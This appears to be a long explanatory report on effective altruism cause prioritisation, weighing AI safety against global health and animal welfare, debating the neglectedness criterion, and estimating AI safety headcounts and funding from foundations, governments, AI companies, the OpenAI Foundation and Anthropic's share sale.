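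Correcting for uncertainty in the estimates can change which cause looks better. The career guide claims that the average recruit to AI safety might save 20 times as many lives as a career of donations to global health. Suppose, then, that donations are estimated to be 100 times as effective as a typical cause, and AI safety 2,000 times. Suppose also that true effectiveness typically varies by a factor of ten between causes, and that the estimates are typically off by a factor of two for donations and 100 for AI safety. If both the differences between causes and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the corrected expected values are about 85 for donations and 38 for AI safety. If the AI safety estimate is typically off by only a factor of ten, its corrected value is about 168, higher than that of donations.

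So a global health advocate can accept the guide's figures as the best available guess and still reasonably give to malaria charities. The same correction counts even more against MacAskill's new areas, because estimates there are rougher than in AI safety.

### Does AI make other causes pointless?

Some effective altruists think AI will soon make work on other causes useless, however it turns out. They give three arguments, each with a doubtful premise. If AI goes well, it will cure malaria and replace factory farms. If it goes badly, everyone will be dead. If the result is somewhere in between, the world will change so much that today's plans will no longer apply, so it would be better to save resources and wait.

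Short timelines matter much less for work that brings benefits quickly. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that AI either ends malaria or kills everyone. A bednet that lasts two years would lose only about 10 percent of its expected value, since the first year's protection would count in full and the second year's would have an 80 percent chance of counting. A research project whose benefits arrive in 15 years would lose over 96 percent. Short timelines are therefore a strong reason to choose faster projects within global health, but not to abandon the field.

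The idea that AI will solve everything assumes that invention is the main obstacle. Effective HIV drugs already exist, and people still die when governments stop paying for them. AI might design a way to produce meat without animals, and with enough investment companies could perhaps build the factories within a few years. But consumers might not want the product, farmers might get it banned, and meat companies would have AI too and could use it to make factory farms cheaper. An AI that faithfully served most people's current preferences would have no particular reason to stop the companies from doing so. In March 2026, Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, wrote for the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* that if AGI went well for humans, there was only about a 30 percent chance that it would go well for animals. He was thinking particularly of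 wild animals.

The argument that extinction would erase the value of other work is strong only if the risk is very high. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. At that level, other work keeps at least 90 percent of its expected value. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent should discount long-term projects heavily, but those include most of MacAskill's new areas, whose benefits come mainly after AGI arrives. Bednets and better conditions for hens help people and animals before then.

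Waiting has drawbacks too. Specialists find other jobs, and if work on a cause stops now, there may be no one left who can use AI well for it later. The uncertainty also affects AI projects, since research on today's systems may not apply to very different ones. People have also overestimated before how completely a technology would change the world. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy, but ordinary diplomacy still mattered.

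These replies show that other causes are still worth something, but their supporters also need to show that AI work isn't more valuable. If AI work does 20 times as much good as global health work, and AI then reduces the value of global health work by 10 percent, the ratio rises only to about 22. Nearly all of the gap comes from the original ratio of 20, which the replies don't address.

A more moderate version of the argument, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50 to 90 percent, is harder to dismiss. But no single discount applies to every project, so advocates of the older causes have to make their case one project at a time. If AI makes it easy to learn how to build biological weapons, controls on the ingredients become more valuable. If AI allows much more intensive factory farming, a ban passed in advance could be worth more than any current reform.

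### What divides the two views

People disagree partly about how important AI is. One commenter on Reardon's post has the impression that half of the potential audience for effective altruism sees AI as clearly the biggest thing going on, while the other half sees it as clearly overhyped. The commenter thinks this makes it hard to run an event that suits both. MacAskill expects AI to change a huge amount within ten years, but he thinks there is a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive by then. He wants a movement that could cope with that, which is one reason to keep the older causes going.

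People who agree about AI can still disagree about how much evidence they need before acting. MacAskill is willing to send people into areas where hardly anyone knows yet what works, because he thinks the stakes are high and the first few people can find out. A donor who wants measured results will see that as a drawback, and so has good reason to prefer bednets to both AI safety and MacAskill's new areas, but no reason to prefer the new areas to AI safety.

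For people already in work, the choice may depend less on either question than on their skills. The commenter who complained about funding said that many effective altruists outside AI agree that AI is the most important issue of the time. But they had followed the movement's advice from a decade earlier, taken PhDs and built careers in other fields, and did not plan to start again.

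## The case against judging causes by neglectedness

Most people who argue about whether to join AI safety agree that an extra person or dollar does less good in a crowded field. Trevor Levin thinks effective altruists rely on that idea far too much. In a comment on the EA Forum, he called the concept of neglectedness a "disaster" for the movement, though he admitted he was exaggerating to provoke. He often hears people reject a project because it isn't neglected, without checking whether they could do something useful there.

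### Looking at the opportunities themselves

Levin regards neglectedness as a rough guide to tractability. If donors have already spent a lot on a problem, they have probably taken the cheapest opportunities, but past spending is weak evidence of this if they spent the money badly. The ITN formula also replaces the question of what more effort would achieve now with two others that may be just as hard. Levin thinks people can use neglectedness to scan thousands of possible causes, but should drop it once they have something specific to examine. It can even be a mildly good sign that many people already work on a problem, since this suggests they think it is solvable.

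His examples come from two very crowded fields. The world spends over $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Coefficient Giving's science programme supported work on computational protein design that won a Nobel Prize. In American politics, effective altruists have started or funded polling and message-testing, which measures how well different arguments persuade voters, and have done it better than established organisations. *Against neglectedness*, another EA Forum post, gives a similar example from animal welfare. Of 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia, only four appeared to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem in that field.

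Several people replied that these examples support judging causes by neglectedness. In their view, "scientific research" is so broad that calling it crowded is like calling shrimp welfare crowded because people give money to animal shelters. They argued that every neglected field lies inside a crowded one, and that the successful grants went to the parts others had missed. Levin accepted the point about science, but said that people dismiss American politics in the same way, by treating it as a single field.

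Another reply concerned counterfactual impact. If many think tanks had planned to run polls on AI safety, and many funders had wanted to pay for them, effective altruists would have achieved little by funding the same polls, however important and tractable the work was. Levin conceded that it matters whether someone else will do the work. But the size of a field is a poor measure of whether someone will. As *Against neglectedness* points out in its comments, a newcomer may be harder to replace in a huge field with a third of the people it needs than in a tiny one with half.

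80,000 Hours agreed in its 2014 note that examining opportunities in detail is better in principle, but gave reasons for sometimes using a shortcut. People have to decide which opportunities to examine first, a point Levin accepts. They also build skills and contacts that they will use years later. Unlike a donor comparing projects that are seeking money now, a student choosing a doctorate can't inspect jobs that don't exist yet.

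The good the movement has lost by dismissing crowded fields is hard to estimate. In *kuhanj's quick takes*, kuhanj believes the loss is enormous and names American politics as a central example. He or she declined to give details in public, and one reader replied that private evidence couldn't count for much. Another noted that the American government's cuts to foreign aid were far larger than all of the movement's global health work. That shows how much is at stake in politics, but not that a few more donors or campaigners could have prevented the cuts.

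### When other donors have already evened things out

Neglectedness is a useful guide to where to give only if other donors leave good opportunities unfunded. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers a case where every donor shares the same values, knows what each cause can achieve and gives where the next dollar does the most good. Whenever one cause offers more than another, these donors move money towards it until the advantage disappears. The next dollar then does equal good in every cause that receives funding, whether its budget is large or small.

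If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar given to a field does k/R of good, where R is the field's budget and k reflects its importance and tractability. A newcomer can look up R but can only estimate k. Suppose the newcomer's estimates of k are the same for two fields, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million. The smaller field's advantage depends on how other donors decided where to give.

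| How other donors chose | k in the larger field, compared with the smaller | Advantage of the next dollar in the smaller field |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to k | the same | 10 times |
| Partly following k | 3.2 times as large | 3.2 times |
| Exactly following k | 10 times as large | none |

In the last case, if k is 10,000 lives in the smaller field, it is 100,000 in the larger one, and saving another life costs $1,000 in both. The larger field's extra funding reflected something the other donors knew, but the newcomer mistook it for crowding. Causes that receive no funding may be even worse, because well-informed donors have looked at them and found better uses for their money.

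The formula still holds under this argument, since anyone who knew the true k would get the right answer. But people who don't know it tend to give problems similar solvability scores. When the post appeared, 80,000 Hours' solvability scores were nearly constant across causes, so neglectedness strongly influenced the ranking. The post suggests assuming instead that more neglected problems are, on average, less solvable.

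Real donors are a long way from this ideal. One commenter compared an underfunded charity with a cheap share. Many experts have probably examined the share and judged it worth little, but perhaps nobody has examined the charity. The commenter wanted more funders to publish lists of the projects they had considered and rejected, as GiveWell does, to help donors tell an unpromising cause from an unexamined one.

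Neglectedness also regains some of its predictive power when donors' values differ. In the earlier example, one donor cares ten times as much about animals as society does but shares its other values. The other donors are well informed and have divided their money among three fields.

| Field | Budget | Cost of a unit of good, by other donors' values | Cost by this donor's values |
|---|---|---|---|
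| Large human health problem | $100 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Small human health problem | $10 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Animal welfare problem | $10 million | $1,000 | $100 |

The two smaller fields are equally neglected, but only the animal welfare problem offers good value for money. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* therefore recommends looking for causes that are neglected for reasons other than their impact. 80,000 Hours suggests estimating how much society cares about an outcome from the trade-offs it makes elsewhere. For example, what people pay to avoid property damage and deaths in general can be used to estimate how much they value preventing a disaster that would cause both. If society spends much less than that on preventing the disaster, something besides indifference is probably part of the reason.

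### Work that needs company

The equilibrium argument keeps the usual assumption of diminishing returns. Donny Feng argues that this assumption suits work whose parts don't affect one another, such as handing out bednets. In other fields, early effort can make later effort more productive. A safety standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, a new technology may need years of investment before it helps anyone, and people get better with practice. The first people in a new field also have to learn everything for themselves, as saulius points out in *A cause can be too neglected*.

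Feng thinks progress in most fields follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then levelling off. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar still supplies only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. Feng concludes that solar, one of his examples, is near the start of the steep part of the curve. But room to grow doesn't prove this. If the cost of panels falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number installed doubles, each extra panel lowers the cost by less than the one before. Returns increase only if this smaller saving applies to enough additional panels to make up the difference.

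*Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, by the philosopher Antonin Broi, focuses on thresholds, where effort achieves little until there is enough of it. Broi imagines two people who each choose between an ordinary charity and a campaign to change an institution. If both choose the charity, they do 1 unit of good. If only one chooses it, the charity does 0.6 units and the campaign fails. If both join the campaign, it succeeds and does 2 units. Someone who expects the other to support the charity can add 0.4 units by supporting it too, but nothing by campaigning alone. Both may therefore stay with the charity, although campaigning together would do twice as much good.

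Broi argues that effective altruists overlook such campaigns because taking the cheapest opportunities first gives them little reason to save or pool their money. Cheap help can also make a larger change harder. When charities provide a service in place of the state, the people most likely to lobby the government for it may turn to the charities instead. Broi claims only that the movement might miss such a campaign if it were the best use of money, not that one currently is.

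The example is just as much a problem for Levin, because someone who looks directly at what the next dollar would achieve in the campaign will see that it achieves nothing. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* compares this way of choosing to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next step without planning ahead. The post defends the formal framework, which can describe a curve of any shape, but recommends considering the whole stretch of the curve that the money might cover. A large funder can do that alone, but a small donor has to guess whether others will give too.

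Broi also concedes that thresholds don't always produce increasing returns, because campaigners rarely know where the thresholds are. For example, a campaign might succeed once its spending reaches some fixed but unknown amount.

- If that amount is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10 million, each extra million adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, so returns are constant.
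- If it could be anything from $1 million to $100 million, and is as likely to be below $10 million as above it, going from $1 million to $10 million adds 50 points. The next $90 million adds only another 50, so returns diminish.
- If it is known to be between $8 million and $10 million, and equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the first $8 million adds nothing and each of the next two million adds 50 points.

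Only the last campaign has increasing returns, and its organisers know the price of success fairly well.

Some research pays off only when it is complete. *Against neglectedness* gives the examples of inventing a vaccine, eliminating a disease and making AI safe, if even a small flaw would be fatal. It concludes that every contribution to such research is worth the same, because somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones. That conclusion leaves out what would happen without the extra contributor. A project that needs 1,000 person-years of work takes 100 people ten years, and each year of work by an extra person brings completion forward by nearly four days. The same project takes 1,000 people one year, and an extra person's year of work brings completion forward by about nine hours. A year of work is again about a tenth as useful in a field ten times as large.

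A deadline would change the answer. If the same project is worthless unless people finish it within five years, it needs 200 workers. Adding one person to a team of 100 makes no difference, but the 200th worker is essential, and the 201st adds only a margin of safety.

*Neglectedness is overrated* makes a related argument about political coalitions, crediting the abolition of slavery to mass movements and to alliances such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. It argues that extra supporters can "crowd in" others, because a larger demonstration is harder to ignore and makes the cause look more respectable. The post speculates that neglectedness is a good guide for charitable donations but a bad one for political action.

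A commenter replied that popular causes still have to compete for limited time and money, and that supporters need specific reasons to think their help would speed up change. Abolition shows that large coalitions can win, but not that the thousandth campaigner did more than the tenth. *Informational lobbying*, a review of broader evidence, found that organisations that lobby more than their opponents on an issue are slightly more likely to win, but it rated the evidence in this area as considerably worse than in other parts of social science.

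### The case for diminishing returns

A comment on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns are the normal case. It begins with Cotton-Barratt's model of easy and hard problems, then cites studies of research productivity, which found that steady percentage growth in technology requires more and more researchers. The commenter thinks this pattern is relevant to charity because much of philanthropy's greatest success came from innovation.

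The post's writer questioned how the studies measured progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But a doubling now adds far more transistors, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many per year as then. Returns to research have diminished if each doubling brings a similar benefit to society, but they have increased if benefits grow in proportion to the number of transistors.

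The two also disagreed about whether political spending has diminishing returns. The commenter said research on lobbying and campaign spending suggests it does. The writer answered that the research compares different issues and elections, and doesn't show that a second dollar spent on the same campaign does less than the first. Similarly, a movement whose recruits bring in more recruits doesn't necessarily have increasing returns. Each recruit may be worth several people, but returns increase only if recruiting gets cheaper, or recruits become more useful, as the movement grows.

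The commenter's best argument is based on how widely charitable projects vary in cost-effectiveness. If donors fund the best project first and then work down the list, overall returns will diminish even if each project has constant returns until it is fully funded. Very cheap projects also can't absorb unlimited money. At $100 per life, a trillion dollars would save ten billion people, more than are alive. Returns must therefore diminish eventually, but it doesn't follow that they have already started to in a particular field.

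A commenter on *Against neglectedness* observed that even if donors pick projects at random, more donors will take more of the best projects by chance. Someone able to identify the best remaining project will then have fewer good ones to choose from.

### Personal fit and the slope of the curve

*Against neglectedness* argues that returns diminish more slowly for bigger problems, because there is more easy work to get through. Creating a robust system of global governance, for example, would occupy far more people than eliminating one parasitic disease.

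In the simple logarithmic model, the value of the next dollar halves whenever the budget doubles, regardless of how much easy work remains. One way to account for the stock of easy work, S, is to set the value of the next dollar at k/(R + S), where R is the current budget and k is a constant. If S is $10 million, growing the budget from $10 million to $100 million cuts that value by 82 percent. If S is $1 billion, the same growth cuts it by only 8 percent. People who agree on the size of AI safety's budget can therefore disagree about the value of the next dollar because they disagree about how much easy work remains.

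*Against neglectedness* argues that personal fit matters more for workers than either neglectedness or the slope, because a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, and someone exceptional in one field may be ordinary in another. It therefore recommends comparing pairings of a person with a cause, rather than causes alone. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that the organization's framework already includes personal fit, and that fit can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. A difference that large would outweigh tenfold growth in a field. Fit matters much less for donors, because their money usually buys the same things whoever earned it.

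### When a cause becomes famous

Set-up costs matter less once a field has organisations and experienced staff. For a cause that has gone from obscure to famous, it matters more why the money arrived and whether the remaining work needs a minimum amount of resources to produce results.

If donors came to AI safety because they learned that the danger was greater than they had thought, or easier to reduce, then the field has grown because its k is high. Someone who already knew that k was high should still expect the next dollar to do less good than before, but someone who had underrated the field should also raise their estimate of k. If donors came because the subject was fashionable, the growth is no reason to raise that estimate. The equilibrium argument becomes stronger only if fame attracts donors who examine the field carefully.

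*Neglectedness is not enough* suggests a way to predict which parts of a famous cause will stay neglected. People may ignore a problem because they reason badly about unlikely or unfamiliar dangers, as the post says of AI and climate change, or because they don't care about those it affects. Neglect caused by poor reasoning is less likely to last, since people have an incentive to protect themselves once they notice a threat. Advocacy that pushes such a problem into the mainstream may be extremely valuable, but only until it succeeds. In AI safety, fame should therefore bring the most support to work that protects people alive today, and less to work that mainly benefits distant generations or AI systems themselves.

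Funding and the workforce may also grow at different rates. The 80,000 Hours staff member who defended the framework suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of the product of funding and talent. If funding quadruples while the workforce stays the same, an extra person adds twice as much to effective resources. But with logarithmic returns, each additional unit of those resources is worth half as much, because the total has doubled. The two effects cancel, so the value of another worker depends only on how many workers there already are. On these assumptions, a large increase in funding makes AI safety less neglected for donors but not for people choosing a career.

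A crowded field can become more attractive as neglected causes grow. Carl Shulman (2019), in *Some personal thoughts on EA and systemic change*, argued that effective altruists' priority causes had small budgets compared with politics, where returns stay fairly level over a wide range of spending. Once the priority causes have grown enough that another dollar does no more good there than in politics, donors should put much of any further money into politics, which can absorb a great deal before its own returns fall. Shulman concluded that political spending should be either a very small or a very large part of the movement's work.

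Thresholds are also most likely to matter in political work, and they are easier to find when a cause is well known. While a cause is obscure, nobody knows how much support a law would need, but once legislators have taken sides, campaigners can count the votes. Another month of work may be worth more than all the earlier months if they are two votes short, or almost nothing if they already have a safe majority.

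## How many people and how much money now go to AI risk

80,000 Hours estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. Philanthropists expect to commit well over $1 billion in 2026. The workforce has grown far more slowly, from a few hundred people to perhaps 1,500. These figures are rough, and published totals disagree mainly because their compilers count different people and kinds of spending.

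### People

Benjamin Hilton made the first careful estimates, writing for 80,000 Hours. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) put the number at about 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. A full-time equivalent is the work of one full-time person, so two people who each work half-time count as one. In a 2022 profile of the problem, Hilton had estimated 300, with an interval of 100 to 1,500. He attributed the increase to a better estimate rather than to growth in the field, as he had spent three or four hours on the first number and about two days on the second.

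The 2023 figure combines three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical research | Governance and strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of organisations | 196 | 151 | 347 |
| A method that also covers relevant academic work | 580 | 100 | 680 |
| An earlier count by Stephen McAleese | 267 | 81 | 348 |

The geometric means of the first two columns of numbers are about 310 and 107, which add up to roughly 420. The method that includes academics gives nearly twice the total of either of the others, so whether to count academics affects the total more than any error in counting staff. Hilton left out people still training for the work and his own colleagues, whose careers advice helps the field indirectly. He guessed that another 800 people worked in supporting roles, but his interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

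*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a fuller count. McAleese searched for organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. He arrived at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. The curve that best fits his technical data rises by 21 percent a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would have gone from 1,100 people in September 2025 to about 1,400 by December 2026.

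The fivefold rise in non-technical work is probably overstated. Organisations founded before 2023 account for nearly 300 of the 500 people, three times his total for 2022. Some of these organisations will have grown, but part of the increase must come from counting organisations that his 2022 total left out.

Readers of McAleese's post disagreed about whom to count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 people there, compared with 10 on the list. He thought the overall total was significantly too low, because many academics work on safety outside safety organisations and several Chinese groups were missing. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought the list's figure of 25 for the centre was too high, since perhaps a quarter of those people work on governing very advanced AI.

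Safety publishing has grown faster than these headcounts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of papers at ten AI conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that by 2025 about 60 percent of safety papers dealt with robustness, defence, capability control or threat modelling. Some of that work protects today's chatbots from abuse, and the researchers doing it may not have seen it as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

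AI companies are the largest gap in McAleese's count. He gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, plus ten governance staff each at DeepMind and OpenAI. He based these figures partly on published research, which would miss people whose work stays internal. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) found a much higher number, roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

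Replacing McAleese's count of 105 company staff with Olson's 373 raises his total for the field from 1,100 to about 1,370. This estimate is crude because the two counts were made half a year apart and Olson's doesn't clearly define safety work, which at a consumer company can include stopping fraud or protecting children. The companies are also growing fast. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

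The same substitution raises McAleese's count of technical researchers from 600 to about 890, if everyone in Olson's count does technical work. That is close to the newest figure, the 1,000 people who work on alignment and control according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, although the guide's figure is a year newer. The guide leaves out governance and advocacy, so the difference between its 1,000 and McAleese's total of 1,100 doesn't show that the field shrank.

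80,000 Hours has also said that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, including risks other than loss of control. People tend to drop the definitions when they repeat such figures. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a figure of 2,000 to 3,500 full-time AI safety researchers in 2025, but an automated check attached to the page found that the source's figure covered everyone working on major AI risks.

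Counting trainees could raise the total further. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than the permanent workforce on McAleese's list. If each fellowship lasts three months, they would add 500 to 600 full-time equivalents that year. Hilton's rules would exclude them until they found a job.

| Date of estimate | People | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
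| 2022, Hilton | 300 (100 to 1,500) | Direct work on existential risk from AI |
| January 2023, Hilton | 400 (200 to 1,000) | The same, from three combined estimates |
| September 2025, McAleese | 1,100 | Technical and non-technical staff, mostly at safety organisations |
| March 2026, Parmy Olson | 373 | Safety staff at four AI companies only |
| 2026, 80,000 Hours | 1,000 | Alignment and control only |

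### Grants

The money is easier to trace, because most of it comes from a few foundations. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
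| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $60 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

Some of these figures are extrapolations. The running total on the website of Longview, which advises wealthy donors, rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the bulletin doubles that to estimate the full year. A few grants may be counted twice, since Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making its own grants. For 2025, the bulletin adds up public grants in two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for that year, but its list of the activities covered doesn't mention policy work.

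These figures are hard to reconcile with the roughly $600 million in AI safety funding that Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies for 2024. Coefficient Giving committed only $168 million that year, and Longview directed less than $30 million. The bulletin's full list reached only about $550 million in 2025, after Coefficient Giving and Longview had each more than doubled their giving. Either the comparison included substantial funding that the bulletin omits, or it overstated AI safety funding. If the true figure for 2024 was nearer $300 million, climate philanthropy was about 40 times as large.

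Commitments can also exceed a year's spending because some grants cover several years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These commitments total about $138 million but add only about $58 million a year to what the two organisations can spend. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and its staff can't have expected the recipients to spend it all by the end of the year. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that still has to hire most of its planned staff.

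If recipients of grants from Coefficient Giving and Longview spend half the money in the year of the award and half in the next, they would spend about $900 million from those two sources in 2026. The smaller funders add nearly $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million covers several subjects, and if a quarter goes to the safety of AI models, that adds about $60 million. Total spending in 2026 would be about $1.2 billion.

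Annual funding has risen roughly 25-fold since 2020 measured by spending, or 35-fold measured by commitments, while the workforce has grown about fivefold. Funding per person in the field has risen from about $170,000 in 2020 to more than $800,000 in 2026, even counting the people paid by companies and governments. Part of the difference goes on things other than staff. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries that can compete with those of AI companies. It is also paying organisations to grow before they strictly need to, because it expects more donors to arrive and thinks money received now is worth more than money in two years.

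### Government institutes

Public budgets for AI safety are small compared with these grants. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a similar institute, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one. Those were starting budgets, and the British institute has grown since. According to McAleese's list, the British institute had 75 people in 2025, the European AI Office 50, and the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 10.

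The grants such bodies make to outsiders can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a round of British seed grants for safeguarding society against AI, worth up to £200,000 each and £4 million in total. That total is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving promised Epoch AI.

International totals are lacking, and existing comparisons don't provide them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on whether they have a national safety institute and a dedicated funding programme, so a tiny programme counts as much as a large one. Based on the institutes' starting budgets and staff numbers, $100–200 million a year looks like a reasonable guess for their combined spending. That excludes most of what China spends, as well as ordinary science funding, which pays for many of the academics missing from the headcounts.

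### AI companies

The companies may spend more on safety than all the donors and governments combined, but their accounts don't show whether they do. In the model, Gan assumes a 5 percent safety share, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The closest the paper comes to evidence is Gan's calculation from one company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. That portion covers training new models, capability research and internal use as well as safety.

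Better bookkeeping would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's share filing, which Gan quotes, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that managers move between uses. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so an accountant would have to decide how to classify, for example, a training method that makes a model both more honest and more useful.

In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months. A safety team with a constant 5 percent share would therefore have four times as much computing power after a year. This makes announcements about the absolute size of a safety budget hard to interpret, because a large increase may reflect a new priority or only that the company has more chips.

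If the 373 people in Olson's count cost $1 million each, which is what some employers pay technical safety researchers, the four companies spend a little under $400 million a year on safety staff. That is a lower limit on their safety spending because it leaves out computing power, which could add far more. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic will spend about $19.5 billion on research and development this year, but outsiders have to guess how much of that goes to safety.

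| Share of research and development that goes to safety | Anthropic | Five companies of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 percent | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 10 percent | $2 billion | $10 billion |

Gan assumes 5 percent of computing for safety and 50 percent for capability research, which would put safety at one eleventh of research computing, near the bottom row. But Gan made that assumption to explore a policy. Safety staff make up 3.4 percent of employees, which is at least a reason to give the upper rows less weight. The headcount is not conclusive, because a company with few safety researchers could still give each of them a lot of computing power.

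### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI became a for-profit company in 2025, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The foundation has pledged $25 billion, to be paid out over more than one year, for curing diseases as well as for what it calls AI resilience. The full pledge is more than ten times the total that the bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides AI resilience into defence against engineered pandemics, protection of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Work on pandemics and cyberattacks counts as AI safety if it is aimed at catastrophic misuse of AI, but research on how chatbots affect teenagers doesn't. The bulletin estimates $250 million for 2026 without separating these areas, and lists only two staff members to distribute the money.

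The foundation is very rich on paper. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began that year with about $14 million on hand and gave $41 million to more than 200 organisations.

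Giving has since sped up. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that over the following months the foundation approved about $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfil. The foundation may well go faster, but for now a sensible estimate of what it adds to AI safety's annual budget is tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars.

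### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Headlines about the resulting charitable wealth combine three promises that different people made on different terms.

The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged some of their own shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. The seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their holdings. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion for the fund and the matched employee pledges, at about $95 a share, excluding the founders' shares. With those included, the total is nearly $250 billion at the offer price.

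| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When shares can be sold or given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | Company has transferred the shares | No timetable for payments |
| Employees' pledges | about $20 billion | Pledged under a company programme | For most, by mid-May 2027 |
| Company's match for employees | about $46 billion | Depends on employees' gifts | Follows the gifts |
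| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not legally binding | Fully by November 2027, partly from about May |

All of these values change with the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' pledge at the last private share price. A few weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and fell to $87.64 two trading days later. By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price, the fund's stake would be worth about $102 billion.

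The sale dates could move up if the company reports certain results early, but little of this wealth can reach charities in 2026. Even then, some employees' gifts will go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later. The law doesn't require these accounts to pay out anything in a given year. The share filing describes the founders' pledge as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have yet to settle the amounts, timing or recipients.

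It is also not clear that most of the money will go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its AI safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The company has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one possibility. It has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or politics, which also excludes some AI safety work.

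Anthropic has promised $200 million for research and action on AI and employment, $150 million for placing early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Only this last gift, about 9 percent of the $440 million total, clearly counts as AI safety funding.

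Employees and founders may choose differently, since several have ties to effective altruism. But charities for other causes are also seeking their money. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing for the windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been stockpiling mobile phones to pay more people. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that putting philanthropic money to use is hard and "not an automatic step".

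It is therefore hard to narrow the range of how much AI safety might receive each year. Employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $76 billion at $95 a share. If 10% of that went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $760 million a year, more than every funder on the bulletin's list gave in 2025. If 2% did over twenty years, that would be $76 million a year, less than Macroscopic Ventures expects to give in 2026.

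### Low and high totals

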